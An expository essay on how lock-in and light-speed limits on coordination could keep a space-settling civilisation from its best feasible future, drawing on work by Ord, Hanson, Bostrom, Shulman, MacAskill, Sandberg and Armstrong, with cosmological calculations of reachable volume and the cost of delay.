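# Lock-in and the speed of coordination across space as limits on reaching the best possible future

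## The question and the terms it needs

Lock-in and slow coordination are two obstacles that philosophers discuss when they ask how good the very long-run future could be. If a civilisation spreads to other stars, and perhaps to other galaxies, its parts can communicate no faster than light, and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Lock-in is, roughly, an event after which some important feature of the civilisation's future has far fewer possible outcomes. The discussion goes back to the late 1990s and draws on cosmology, ethics and strategy.

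Suppose two groups leave the Solar System in opposite directions. One group, the planters, wants to fill its territory with as many flourishing lives as it can support. The other, the wardens, wants to settle thinly and keep most worlds wild. Before they part, they sign a plan that divides the stars evenly and forbids both groups from creating minds that suffer. Each group then settles around stars 1,000 light years from the Sun. Long afterwards, the planters conclude that the clause on suffering overlooks a kind of mind nobody had imagined, and they ask the wardens to amend the plan. The request takes 2,000 years to arrive, and the reply takes another 2,000. The whole exchange lasts about as long as the time between the Bronze Age and today, and the planters who read the reply may no longer want what their ancestors asked for.

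Could a civilisation spread across space agree and act together soon enough to come near the best future open to it? Would it help if its groups locked in their values or territorial claims before they separated, or would that only preserve the mistakes they started with?

### A scale for futures

Judging whether a future is "near the best" requires a way to measure its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies how advanced technology could shape the long-run future, propose one in *No Easy Eutopia*. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. They give that future a value of 1, and a future in which humanity soon dies out a value of 0. They value other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two. If a third future for certain is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble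 between the best future and extinction, it is worth 0.5; if the gamble is better, the third future is worth less. A future worse than extinction has a value below 0.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future worth at least 0.9 a "near-best future", or "eutopia", and one worth at least 0.5 a "mostly-great future". The problem of coordination arises at either threshold, so "near-best future" is used here in the looser sense of a future that achieves most of the value of the best feasible one.

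Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all happy and free, with war and needless suffering gone. On a moral view that counts each additional good life, even this could score close to 0 on the scale, because a whole galaxy of flourishing might hold billions of times more value than a single solar system. One of them warns in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a score of, say, one in 100,000 does not mean a future is barren, since our own world with all its pain removed might score no higher. But the wardens think a cosmos full of settlements would be a catastrophe, and Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some reasonable moral views do not allow numerical comparisons at all.

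MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, uses a calculation to argue that the upper end of the scale matters even though civilisation might not survive the century. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future it gets if it survives is worth 0.1. Removing every risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Raising the value of surviving futures to 1 would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. The calculation uses the model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which multiplies the probability of survival by the expected value of the future given survival. The inputs are illustrative, though MacAskill says they are close to his own views, and the ratio depends heavily on the 0.1. Someone who expects surviving civilisations to end up near 0.9 by default will see little room for improvement, and so little reason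 to worry about lock-in or the speed of coordination.

### Light delay, expansion and horizons

In a universe that did not expand, the speed of light would only delay messages between the two groups, and every message would eventually arrive. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) shows in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the effects of any two events in such a universe can eventually meet somewhere.

Our universe is expanding. Distant galaxies recede from one another like marks on a stretching rubber band, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Gravity binds the Milky Way to the 54 other galaxies in what astronomers call the Local Group, so expansion will widen the gaps between such groups but not the 2,000 light years between the planters and the wardens.

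Because ordinary distances keep changing, cosmologists often use comoving distance, which is the distance along a grid that stretches with space. The comoving distance between two galaxies is their ordinary distance at some moment divided by the scale factor, which is the size of space at that moment relative to its size today. Galaxies keep nearly fixed positions on this grid, but light takes longer and longer to cross each square as the squares stretch.

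On the standard cosmological model, the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light that leaves Earth today can only ever reach places that are now within 16.5 billion light years. The sphere of that radius is the reachable universe (Ord calls it the "affectable universe"), and cosmologists call its edge the event horizon. Ord explains that this edge lies beyond the distance at which galaxies begin to recede faster than light, though people often assume the two are the same. Light can reach some galaxies that are now receding faster than light because the stretching of the space it has already crossed adds to its distance from Earth.

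Two groups travelling in opposite directions lose contact well before either reaches the edge of the region accessible from Earth. Suppose that each flies at almost the speed of light to a galaxy at comoving distance *d*. Light leaving now can cover at most 16.5 billion light years of comoving distance, and the flight uses up *d* of that. A message from one group to the other must then cross 2*d*, so it arrives only if 3*d* is less than 16.5 billion light years, or *d* is less than 5.5 billion. A question and its answer need 5*d* in total, which lowers the limit to 3.3 billion. Beyond 5.5 billion light years, the planters and the wardens could each settle a galaxy that Earth can reach, but neither would ever receive a message the other sent after arriving.

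All of this assumes that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ord says explicitly that this model is not settled science, and that the limits would need to be recalculated if the expansion were not accelerating. The 2,000-year delay within the Milky Way would remain either way.

### What coordination consists of

Splitting coordination into four abilities is more useful than treating it as one, because distance weakens some of them more than others.

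The groups must be able to *agree* on a plan, which is easy while they still share a solar system and much harder afterwards. They must be able to *verify* that the other side keeps to the plan. At 2,000 light years, all evidence is 2,000 years old, and much of it will be whatever the other side chose to transmit. They must be able to *enforce* the plan by penalizing breaches. News of a breach takes 2,000 years to arrive, and a punitive fleet needs at least as long to travel back, so the wardens could cheat for at least 4,000 years before the fleet reached them. And they must be able to *revise* the plan when one of them learns something new, which means agreeing on a new plan, then verifying and enforcing it.

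A civilisation might keep some of these abilities and lose others. If the planters and the wardens had inspected each other's institutions closely before departure, and had built them to police the treaty from within, they might verify and enforce it quite well without communicating again. But the treaty would be hard to revise, because institutions that can preserve it without supervision for thousands of years would also resist changes to it.

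How much this matters depends on how confident the groups were when they signed. MacAskill thinks people today should assume they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and that committing now to a particular vision would be "a great mistake". He wants society to aim for "viatopia", a state from which it can steer towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Steering requires the ability to revise earlier commitments, so anyone who shares his uncertainty should be slow to give up that ability in exchange for enforcement.

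Distance also has advantages. Ord observes that once groups of galaxies lose contact, a war or a disastrous ideology in one can no longer spread to the others, so each can have more freedom in how it runs itself. Much of the purpose of treaties is to keep neighbours from harming each other, and groups that can't reach each other don't need them for that. Contact matters a great deal to the planters if they care what happens in the other half of the stars, but less if they only want to be left alone with their own half.

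### Three accounts of lock-in

In *The precipice* (2020), a book on risks to humanity's long-run potential, Ord describes a civilisation losing that potential by "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He treats lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions, recounts one of his categories, the "undesired dystopia", a world that its people do not want but cannot coordinate to leave. Ord's account fits the planters' trouble rather well, since two settlements that both regret their treaty but cannot arrange to amend it would be stuck in this way.

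Ord's definition is hard to apply to people who could change things but never will. Suppose the wardens design their descendants to hold the treaty sacred. The descendants could vote to repeal it tomorrow but almost certainly won't, and it is unclear whether that makes change almost impossible. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject the definition for this reason in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which argues that human-level artificial intelligence would let institutions preserve their goals for millions of years. They point out that applying the definition requires first settling which beings have which options, which is often hard to do for beings designed to dislike certain changes.

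Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the future locks in at some time if, before then, there is notable uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability. These probabilities are the odds that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course. Value lock-in is the special case in which the feature is the values of all powerful actors. Many sets of values are possible beforehand, and afterwards every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller subset and is very unlikely to leave it. This condition counts as lock-in if it lasts millions of years, even if it eventually ends.

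Human extinction is a lock-in event by this definition. So, they say, is the moment when many independent groups send out settlement waves in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. They use "global coordination" to mean something like a singleton, a single decision-making order at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own position and control the main features of its domain. The example shows why it matters to specify *what* has locked in. Once the planters and the wardens part for good, no single order will ever govern both, but what each of them will value may be more open than before. Conversely, Finnveden and colleagues think settlements too far apart to communicate could still share locked-in values if each carried an exact and stable copy.

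They admit that the definition has a weakness. Suppose one group fixes its first guess about the good society in a weekend, while another deliberates for ten thousand years and becomes very unlikely to change its mind, though it still listens to arguments. The observer's odds could be identical for both groups, so the definition would classify them the same way, even though most people would call the first group reckless and the second wise.

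William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls their definition the best he knows but still finds the term "lock-in" awkward, largely because it ordinarily suggests that something stays the same. The blog post *Weak point in most important century* uses the word in that sense, for a society whose rulers or dominant ideologies stay in place indefinitely. But a society might also be trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust, where no single state lasts. Similarly, the long-run future could depend on whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligent machines, even if the winner's government changes beyond recognition over the following centuries.

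MacAskill's preferred concept is persistent path-dependence. An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily not have occurred, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. MacAskill built the concept to answer people who think that everything we do, short of causing or preventing extinction, will wash out over millions of years, and it answers them well. It is less suited to cosmology. In around 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut the Local Group off from every other group of galaxies. That separation is effectively permanent, but it is not path-dependent because it will happen whatever anyone decides. The third condition also excludes some permanent effects that could easily have been different. For example, an accident of timing might put the planters in a galaxy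 that the wardens would otherwise have had, but it does not qualify if nobody can say which would have been better. Persistent path-dependence is the right concept for deciding what to do, while the broader idea of lock-in is better for describing which possibilities are no longer open.

### How the window could close

Three different processes could put a near-best future beyond the two groups, and they run at very different speeds.

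Galaxies are receding past the horizon beyond which we can never reach them. No treaty can stop this, but it is slow. The reachable universe loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year.

Rivals may settle space first. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that settlers in the early period will capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, so if first arrivals may keep what they find, a very small number of actors could end up in control. MacAskill adds that the first division could last indefinitely under defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than taking it. Trade and gifts might move some stars around later, but the first claimants would have set the starting point. Other rules also have drawbacks. An auction favours whoever is richest at the time, and equal shares for everyone alive would give many stars to people who would waste them or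 use them harmfully.

Values may also become fixed while every galaxy is still within reach and no star has been claimed. This may not happen at any specific date. Finnveden and colleagues describe a group that makes itself a little more stable and grows a little surer of its views each century, until it is very unlikely to change its mind, even though no one decided on that outcome. Fixing values is not always a loss. Some fixed commitments, such as those to basic rights, might keep worse values from taking over.

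Solving one of these problems can make another worse. If the planters hurry to claim stars before their rivals do, they will carry whatever values they hold at the time. If both groups fix their values before they leave, they will have less need to talk, but they will also be less able to repair the treaty when they discover its flaw. If they stay at home until they understand each other, they will lose very few galaxies. But this works only if nobody else sets out in the meantime, and a promise to stay at home is another agreement that somebody has to verify and enforce.

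## 1998 to 2012: cheap delay and the danger of uncoordinated expansion

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out what might happen if many groups raced to colonize space and nobody governed the race. He concluded that the colonists at the front would eventually care about little except staying there, whatever their ancestors had cared about.

### Selection at the frontier

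Space in Hanson's model is a desert dotted with "oases", such as stars, that hold most of the usable matter. A "seed", a probe that can copy itself from local materials, lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. If each colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the trip, each colony has *G* = *N*/*A* daughter colonies on average. Colonists can raise *G* by growing richer before they launch, or by sending seeds on shorter and slower flights. Either choice lowers the average speed of the lineage, which is *x*/*T*, where *x* is the distance between a colony and its daughter and *T* is the time between their landings.

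Suppose that every colony at the front has two daughters. After 20 generations, one colony has about a million descendants, far more than the lineage needs to survive. Any descendant that launches a little earlier or flies a little faster will lose more seeds, but its lineage can survive the losses and will pull ahead until it forms the front. This can happen again as long as *G* stays above 1. At *G* = 1, a faster lineage would die out. Hanson therefore finds that at a stable front, on average only one of a colony's seeds settles a new oasis, whether the colony launches a thousand or a trillion.

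Small delays add up over such a race. Suppose two lineages both hop 100 light years at a time at half the speed of light, so each flight lasts 200 years. One launches its seeds after a century at each stop, while the other stays 50 years longer to make music and raise children in comfort. Crossing 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, takes 1,000 hops, so the second lineage arrives 50,000 years late. Its members may be content, but others will already hold the oases ahead of them, even if nobody in either lineage wanted to win. *The Great Filter*, Hanson's essay on why we see no signs of alien civilisations, describes the same pressure on colonists who fly too slowly, stay too long or decline to reproduce.

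The race also uses up resources. If the risk of losing a seed is the same in every light year, halving that risk reduces *A* to its square root. A million seeds with better armour are then as effective as a trillion plain ones, so a colony would be willing to use up to a million times the resources per seed to get that armour. Most colonists eventually fall behind the front through bad luck, but in the model they keep their ancestors' priorities, so they go on chasing it from poorer and poorer oases and build nothing that lasts. Hanson compares the outcome to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He suggests that such a wave of colonisation may have passed the Solar System long ago, which would explain why the stars around us look unused.

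Some of the model's assumptions are there for convenience. Hanson begins with identical oases, for example, but later shows that most of his results hold for a mixture. The conclusion about values depends on stronger assumptions. Colonists must differ in what they want and pass those wants on fairly faithfully, so that selection can act on the differences. They must be free to act on their wants, and the race must last many generations. Nobody can reserve an empty oasis from a distance, so whoever lands first keeps it. Hanson thinks such reservations would be especially hard to enforce against seeds flying at a good fraction of light speed. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), which retells the argument without equations, adds that no seed can travel a million light years quickly and reliably in one voyage, so colonists have to stop often. Although people often cite the model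 as a forecast, Hanson claims there only that it has at least a 5 per cent chance of describing at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now.

In March 1998, Wei Dai objected to the paper that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions, so their interiors might be left almost untouched. Hanson replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that he doubted the interiors would stay that way for long, but that somebody would have to model it. Ten years later he conceded much of the point. A lineage can stay competitive at the front while occasionally leaving behind a few colonists who give up the chase. Those colonists can develop an abandoned oasis, resettle its neighbours and hold them indefinitely, because travel takes so many resources that conquering an oasis would use up more than the oasis is worth. Long after the front has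 passed, the character of a region depends mainly on what these colonists wanted. Hanson calls their strategies "somewhat arbitrary", since the race selects only weakly against staying put. On this version, selection decides who reaches a region first but has much less influence on what eventually happens there.

### What a late start costs

If the race is dangerous, civilisation might do better to wait until it can prevent one. *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), estimates how many lives would be lost by waiting to settle the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. Bostrom takes it to contain 10¹³ stars. A structure built around one star might perform 10⁴² computing operations per second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century,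 a century's delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. He also gives a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that computers could host people. It assumes 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star, which still gives more than ten trillion lives lost per second.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor expanding as fast as possible. Delay postpones the good future, while an existential catastrophe would prevent nearly all of it, either by wiping out Earth-originating intelligent life or by drastically and permanently limiting its potential. He says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

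Suppose civilisation has a probability *p* of eventually settling the supercluster, and can then flourish for *T* years, each equally valuable. The expected value is *pT*. A safer plan that adds 0.01 to the probability but starts *d* years later is worth (*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*), so the two plans are equally good when *d* = 0.01*T*/(*p* + 0.01). If *p* is 0.8, the acceptable delay is about 12 million years when *T* is a billion years, and about 120 million when *T* is ten billion. Galaxies moving out of reach hardly change the result, since the reachable universe would lose only about a quarter of one per cent of its volume in 12 million years.

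On the same inputs, a century's delay is worth accepting if it reduces the risk by roughly one in ten million. But the calculation is just as sensitive to increases in risk. If waiting a century raises the risk by one in a million, perhaps because rivals at home drift towards war, the expected loss from the extra risk is about ten times the loss from the delay. Bostrom shows that delay itself loses little value, but whether it is safe depends on what people do in the meantime.

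His ranking also depends on ethics. It assumes that a life is worth no less because many other good lives exist, and that its value doesn't depend on when it is lived. Utilitarians usually accept both assumptions. Someone who cares about friendship, character or beauty could accept them too, provided these goods also add up across people. Bostrom thinks the conclusion could hold even with some discounting of later goods, but at 1 per cent a year, a delay of little more than one year would cancel the benefit of a percentage point of safety. For that point to justify even a century's delay, the rate would have to be about 0.01 per cent a year or less.

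On a "person-affecting" view, which considers only people who exist now or will exist anyway, lives that never begin don't count as a loss. Extinction would still take, in Bostrom's example, an average of 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a terrible disaster but one comparable to poverty and disease. Speed matters more on this view if people alive today have even a small chance of living long enough to enjoy the settled universe, because every delay means that more of them die first. The wardens would not count an empty star as waste.

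### Keeping everyone at home

Bostrom makes his comparison as though civilisation made one choice, but a group gains nothing by waiting ten million years if its neighbour leaves tomorrow. Hanson argues that the crucial period for coordination is when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. While the economy around Earth is still growing quickly, a group that sneaks off can expect richer and better-equipped pursuers to overrun it. Once growth slows, the pursuers lose that advantage, and after enough groups with enough different aims have left, nobody behind them can threaten or reward them effectively.

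Competing groups may have their own reasons to wait until then. In the 1998 model, colonists following the fastest strategy generally leave home only when local growth has begun to slow. Anders Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reaches a similar result with a different argument. Over a billion light years, at close to the speed of light, a speed advantage of one part in a billion makes up for leaving a year late, so competing groups should wait while their technology is still improving. But waiting benefits the richer group most. If both groups launch at technological maturity and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send the same probes to the same destinations using more energy, and arrive first everywhere. The poorer group therefore has a reason to leave early and in secret.

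Bostrom thought that restraining this kind of competition might require a singleton, the single highest-level order described earlier. His fuller argument, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), contrasts agents who spend some of their resources on things we value, such as play, art and companionship, with agents who spend everything on surviving and multiplying. If the things we value stop helping agents survive and multiply, unrestrained competition could gradually eliminate everything we care about while still producing complex and intelligent organisations. One community can tax or forbid the pure multipliers, but it then falls behind communities that don't. Bostrom argues that under those conditions only a policy that covers everyone can work, since it has to change which ways of living succeed.

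Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, lists a race to burn up the cosmic commons among the problems a singleton could solve, and cites Hanson's model as predicting the race without one. This slightly overstates the result, because the model also requires varied values, many generations and no enforceable claims to empty stars, though it is hard to see who but a singleton would enforce those claims. Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another, or a set of values on which every advanced culture converges. The last two look more promising for the planters and the wardens, whose patrols would take thousands of years to arrive. Any central authority would have to be in place before they left, since a government on Earth is not a singleton if independent colonies exist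 within its reach.

He also saw a danger in a singleton: "All the eggs are in one basket", so if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and better societies nearby may inspire reform. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to provide these checks. A good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies inside itself, but with sufficiently advanced surveillance and mind control even a bad one might last forever, locking in its values for everybody. By the arithmetic above, a one-percentage-point risk of permanently losing nearly all of the future's value is as bad as 12 million years of delay, so a singleton is worth having only if the race it prevents would probably be worse.

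### Expanding first and spending later

In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that the race might do very little damage to anyone's values. If so, much of this risk would not be worth taking. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as quickly as possible. Hanson's 1998 reasoning suggests that the Locusts would take nearly everything, but the Eudaimonians can copy them by racing at almost full speed, building only what they need for the race, and waiting to create happy lives until the most distant reachable galaxies have owners.

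The Eudaimonians' only handicap is that their probes must carry an extra instruction about what to do at the end. A self-copying probe already needs star maps, blueprints and a capable artificial intelligence, which could easily fill exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of storage. Shulman guesses that the instruction might add a billionth to that, and that the storage is a small part of the probe's mass, so the probe might lose a trillionth of its speed. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the Locusts by a hundredth of a light year, or less than four days' travel at light speed. Chance differences in the spacing of stars and in collisions with debris would have a much larger effect.

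In infinite space, even a disadvantage of one trillionth would eventually be fatal to the Eudaimonians. Cosmic expansion helps them because it makes the competition finite, which also limits the resources they must use up to compete. Sacrificing a star system to speed up somebody else's probe makes sense when billions of galaxies are still unclaimed, but very little when only a few are. Shulman adds that an even split with the Locusts, if nothing were wasted, could be half as good as having everything. On the scale used earlier, that could be the difference between a mostly-great future and one close to zero.

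Hanson broadly agreed. He replied that a group that controls a large fraction of the initial frontier can control a large fraction of what remains at the end, but only if it competes as hard as everyone else until its oases are too far behind the front to matter. He thought this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

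That seems right, but the strategy doesn't suit all values equally. It suits the planters, who don't much mind when the good lives begin. The wardens could race ahead and post a guard at each star, but every launch site would consume some of the wilderness they set out to protect. A ban on creating minds that suffer has to hold during the race, so a group that honoured it would fall behind if probes with suffering minds flew faster. And two patient groups that race each other still use up resources that a treaty could have saved, even if both keep their values intact.

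### If values drift, or speed is expensive

Shulman's reply depends on colonists still wanting the same thing when the race is over. If each copying of the instruction had a one in 1,000 chance of corrupting it, only about 37 per cent of lineages would carry the original after 1,000 hops. Travelling 10 billion light years in hops of 100 light years would require 100 million successive copies, so the error rate would have to be well below one in 100 million to preserve the original in nearly all lineages. Shulman points out that digital systems can compare redundant copies and correct errors far better than living things can.

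Selection would not help. It tends to remove faults that slow a probe down, because their carriers fall behind. But a fault in an instruction that will lie unused for billions of years doesn't disadvantage its carriers, so it can spread by luck, much as cave fish lose the eyes they no longer need. The colonists at the finish would therefore probably not all be Locusts. They might want almost anything, rather like the people who stay behind in Hanson's later chapter. For the planters that could be nearly as bad, since most arbitrary aims would not involve filling worlds with flourishing lives.

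Whether selection reshapes colonists' values depends heavily on how many times probes copy themselves, and that depends on how far a probe can fly without stopping. Sandberg describes his earlier work, in which a civilisation uses a small part of one solar system to send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, where they copy themselves and spread to the stars. This takes so few generations that copying errors and selection would have little time to act. Hanson rules out this scenario by assuming that colonists can't cross even a million light years in one fast, reliable voyage. Their disagreement about whether selection will reshape values is therefore largely about engineering.

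Even without copying errors, colonists who can think may change their minds about what they want. Shulman allows for this by suggesting that senders could instruct their probes to obey later orders that travel behind the front. The senders could then join the race before deciding on their final aim. But somebody at home has to remain trustworthy long enough to send the orders, and the orders have to arrive before the receiving galaxy passes out of contact.

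The reply is weaker if a group's values slow its expansion. Suppose two groups start *d* light years apart and one is slower by a small fraction *h*. Geometry shows that the slower group reaches first only the places inside a sphere about *d*/*h* light years across, with its home close to the side facing its rival. The faster group takes everything else. With neighbours 10 light years apart and Shulman's handicap of a trillionth, the sphere is 10 trillion light years wide, far wider than the reachable universe, so the split is almost even. With a handicap of one part in a billion, it is 10 billion light years wide, and the slower group begins to lose a serious share. With a handicap of 1 per cent, it is only 1,000 light years wide. The planters and the wardens are 2,000 light years apart, so a 1 per cent handicap would leave the slower of them with a region about 200,000 light years across,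 roughly the size of one galaxy.

A handicap of 1 per cent is not absurd if carrying out one's values requires forbidding certain fuels or kinds of mind, or living well along the way. Its effect depends on how hard it is to gain extra speed. Sandberg calculates that if a civilisation makes a fraction *f* of its stock of matter into probes, and converts the rest into energy with perfect efficiency to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. Converting half the stock into energy gives 87 per cent of light speed. Converting nine-tenths gives 99.5 per cent, but leaves a fifth as many probes. Probes also need fuel to brake. To stop from 87 per cent of light speed, a probe with a perfect photon rocket must weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload, and one with a fusion rocket tens of thousands of times as much. Above some speed, which depends on the probe's design and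 the dust in its path, losses from collisions rise so steeply that extra energy hardly helps.

If every racer reaches the same speed limit, the Locusts gain nothing from their single-mindedness and Shulman's conclusion holds. If the limit is too high for anyone to reach, the group that can use the most energy has the advantage, so a group with generous aims and plenty of energy could beat Locusts who have little. The Eudaimonians do badly when using more energy increases speed and their principles take a larger share of their energy than the Locusts divert from the race. In that case, an agreement to cap everyone's speed would be worth far more to them than what Shulman's two civilisations would have to give up for one.

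Patience also makes sense only if colonists can keep what they claim. Sandberg assumes they can, because an owner able to turn matter into energy could destroy a star system's resources before an invader could use them. In Hanson's later chapter, conquest is likewise unprofitable. Without such defence-dominance, the race would continue after every galaxy had been claimed. The Eudaimonians would have to keep putting resources into weapons for as long as the Locusts did, and would have to postpone creating happy lives until then.

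## 2013 to 2021: how much of the universe can be reached, and what waiting costs

Bostrom could rank safety above speed because delay loses so little, and Shulman's patient colonists could wait because the race to colonize space eventually ends. Both points come from the same cosmology, which also gives the amount of the universe that can be reached. But the basic calculation assumes that the universe beyond Earth is uninhabited, and the loss from waiting would be different if another civilization were already expanding through it.

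### Why travel has a limit

In a short time d*t*, light covers an ordinary distance of *c* d*t*, where *c* is its speed. On the comoving grid it covers only *c* d*t*/*a*(*t*), because the squares have stretched by the scale factor *a*(*t*), which equals 1 today. Adding up these steps from now (*t*₀) into the infinite future gives the greatest comoving distance that anything leaving today could ever cross:

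*R*ₘₐₓ = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*), from *t*₀ to ∞

This total is finite only if the steps shrink fast enough. If *a* grows as *t* to the power *p*, that requires *p* to be greater than 1, which is also the condition for the expansion to accelerate. In a universe containing only ordinary and dark matter, *p* would be 2/3, and a ray of light would eventually reach any given galaxy.

On the standard model, distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they were already doing so, light would cross about 8.7 billion light years of the grid during the first doubling, 4.3 billion during the next and 2.2 billion during the one after that. The total would creep towards 17.3 billion and never pass it. The true limit is slightly lower because space is now expanding faster than its long-run rate. To get the exact figure, we can rewrite the integral in terms of *a*:

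*R*ₘₐₓ = (*c*/*H*₀) ∫ d*a* / (*a*² √(0.308 *a*⁻³ + 0.692)), from 1 to ∞

Here *H*₀ is today's expansion rate, 0.308 is the share of the universe's energy in matter, and 0.692 is the share in dark energy, the unknown component that drives the acceleration. With Ord's values, *c*/*H*₀ is 14.4 billion light years and the integral is about 1.145, and multiplying them gives his 16.5 billion light years.

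A ship that travels at a steady fraction *F* of light speed can get *F* times as far as light can, so it can reach *F*³ of the volume. At a tenth of light speed, that is a thousandth. Ord finds that travellers moving at a steady speed would reach half of the galaxies open to them within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion, while many stars are still burning.

The limit of 16.5 billion light years assumes the standard cosmological model. Ord sorts the alternatives by *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. The standard model sets *w* at −1, and the measurements available to him in 2021 put it within about 10 per cent of that. The limit would still be finite for any *w* between −1 and −1/3, but would disappear above −1/3. If *w* is below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a civilisation might have much less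 time to wait.

### What a delay costs

Waiting a year removes the first year of the integral, which shortens *R*ₘₐₓ by one light year because *a* is 1 today. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost is 3/*R*ₘₐₓ, with *R*ₘₐₓ in light years. This is one part in 5.5 billion (Ord rounds it to one in five billion), or about three galaxies a year.

Multiplying the yearly loss by the number of years works well for short delays but overstates the loss for long ones. As space expands, each further year removes less than one light year of comoving distance, and removing a light year from the radius of a smaller sphere reduces its volume by less. For a billion years, multiplication gives a loss of 18 per cent, while integrating with Ord's parameters gives just under 17. His table gives a rounded "~20%". The galaxy counts below assume his estimate of 17.5 billion galaxies within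 reach.

| Delay | Reachable volume lost | Galaxies lost | Usable energy a Sun-like star radiates away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.00018% | 32,000 | 0.0000012% |
| 1 million years | 0.018% | 3.2 million | 0.00012% |
| 100 million years | 1.8% | 315 million | 0.012% |
| 1 billion years | 17% | 2.9 billion | 0.12% |

The last column accounts for the fuel that stars burn while nobody is collecting their light. How much this loss matters depends on what else a civilisation could do with a star. The Sun turns about one part in 15 trillion of its mass into light each year. Ord notes that matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, far more than a star ever releases by shining. If a civilisation could convert a whole star this way, a year of uncollected sunlight would waste one part in 850 billion of the available energy, some 150 times less than the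 yearly loss to expansion.

The comparison is much closer for a civilisation that can only gather natural starlight. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so each year it gives off one part in ten billion of its lifetime output. Including this lost light would make the total loss from waiting roughly 50% larger than the figures in the table's second column. Red dwarfs, which can burn for trillions of years, lose a far smaller share each year.

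A civilisation may even have a reason to save energy for later, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that a civilisation that waited 500 billion years might get a trillion times as much computation from the same energy, if its hardware could work in such cold. He also notes that other researchers have questioned the idea. But this is only a reason to use energy late, and Shulman's colonists would still have to claim distant galaxies early.

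In *The Precipice*, Ord rejects "a grand strategy of haste" because he judges the loss from delay in relative terms. Each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, which is enormous by human standards, but the gains from waiting, such as a safer departure or a wiser plan, apply to all the other galaxies. He says a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion. A third of that increase would be enough, because reachable volume grows with the cube of speed. By the same reasoning, a civilisation able to travel steadily at half the speed of light would break even if it waited nearly eight billion years for engines that could reach 80 per cent.

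### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) examines whether anyone could make these journeys by working out in detail the plan mentioned earlier for launching probes at every reachable galaxy from a single solar system.

Each probe carries a "replicator", a self-copying machine like Hanson's seeds. Armstrong and Sandberg assume it weighs 30 grams, including its artificial intelligence and manipulator arms. To support such a small mass, they point out that an acorn can weigh a gram and still grow into an oak, which is in effect a large, solar-powered factory for making acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 using very cautious assumptions.

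The energy comes from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, made by taking Mercury apart. Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels power mining, the mined material becomes more collectors, and the extra power speeds up the mining. Even if it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector, this process uses up the planet in 31 years, with most of the mass going in the last four. Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, then fire the probes, which need to carry fuel only for braking.

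| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Galaxies reached | Solar output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | antimatter | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The times assume that the swarm turns a third of the sunlight into usable power and that the launchers waste half of that power. With the 500-tonne replicator, the times rise to between about 900 and 11,400 years, which is still negligible compared with the length of the flight.

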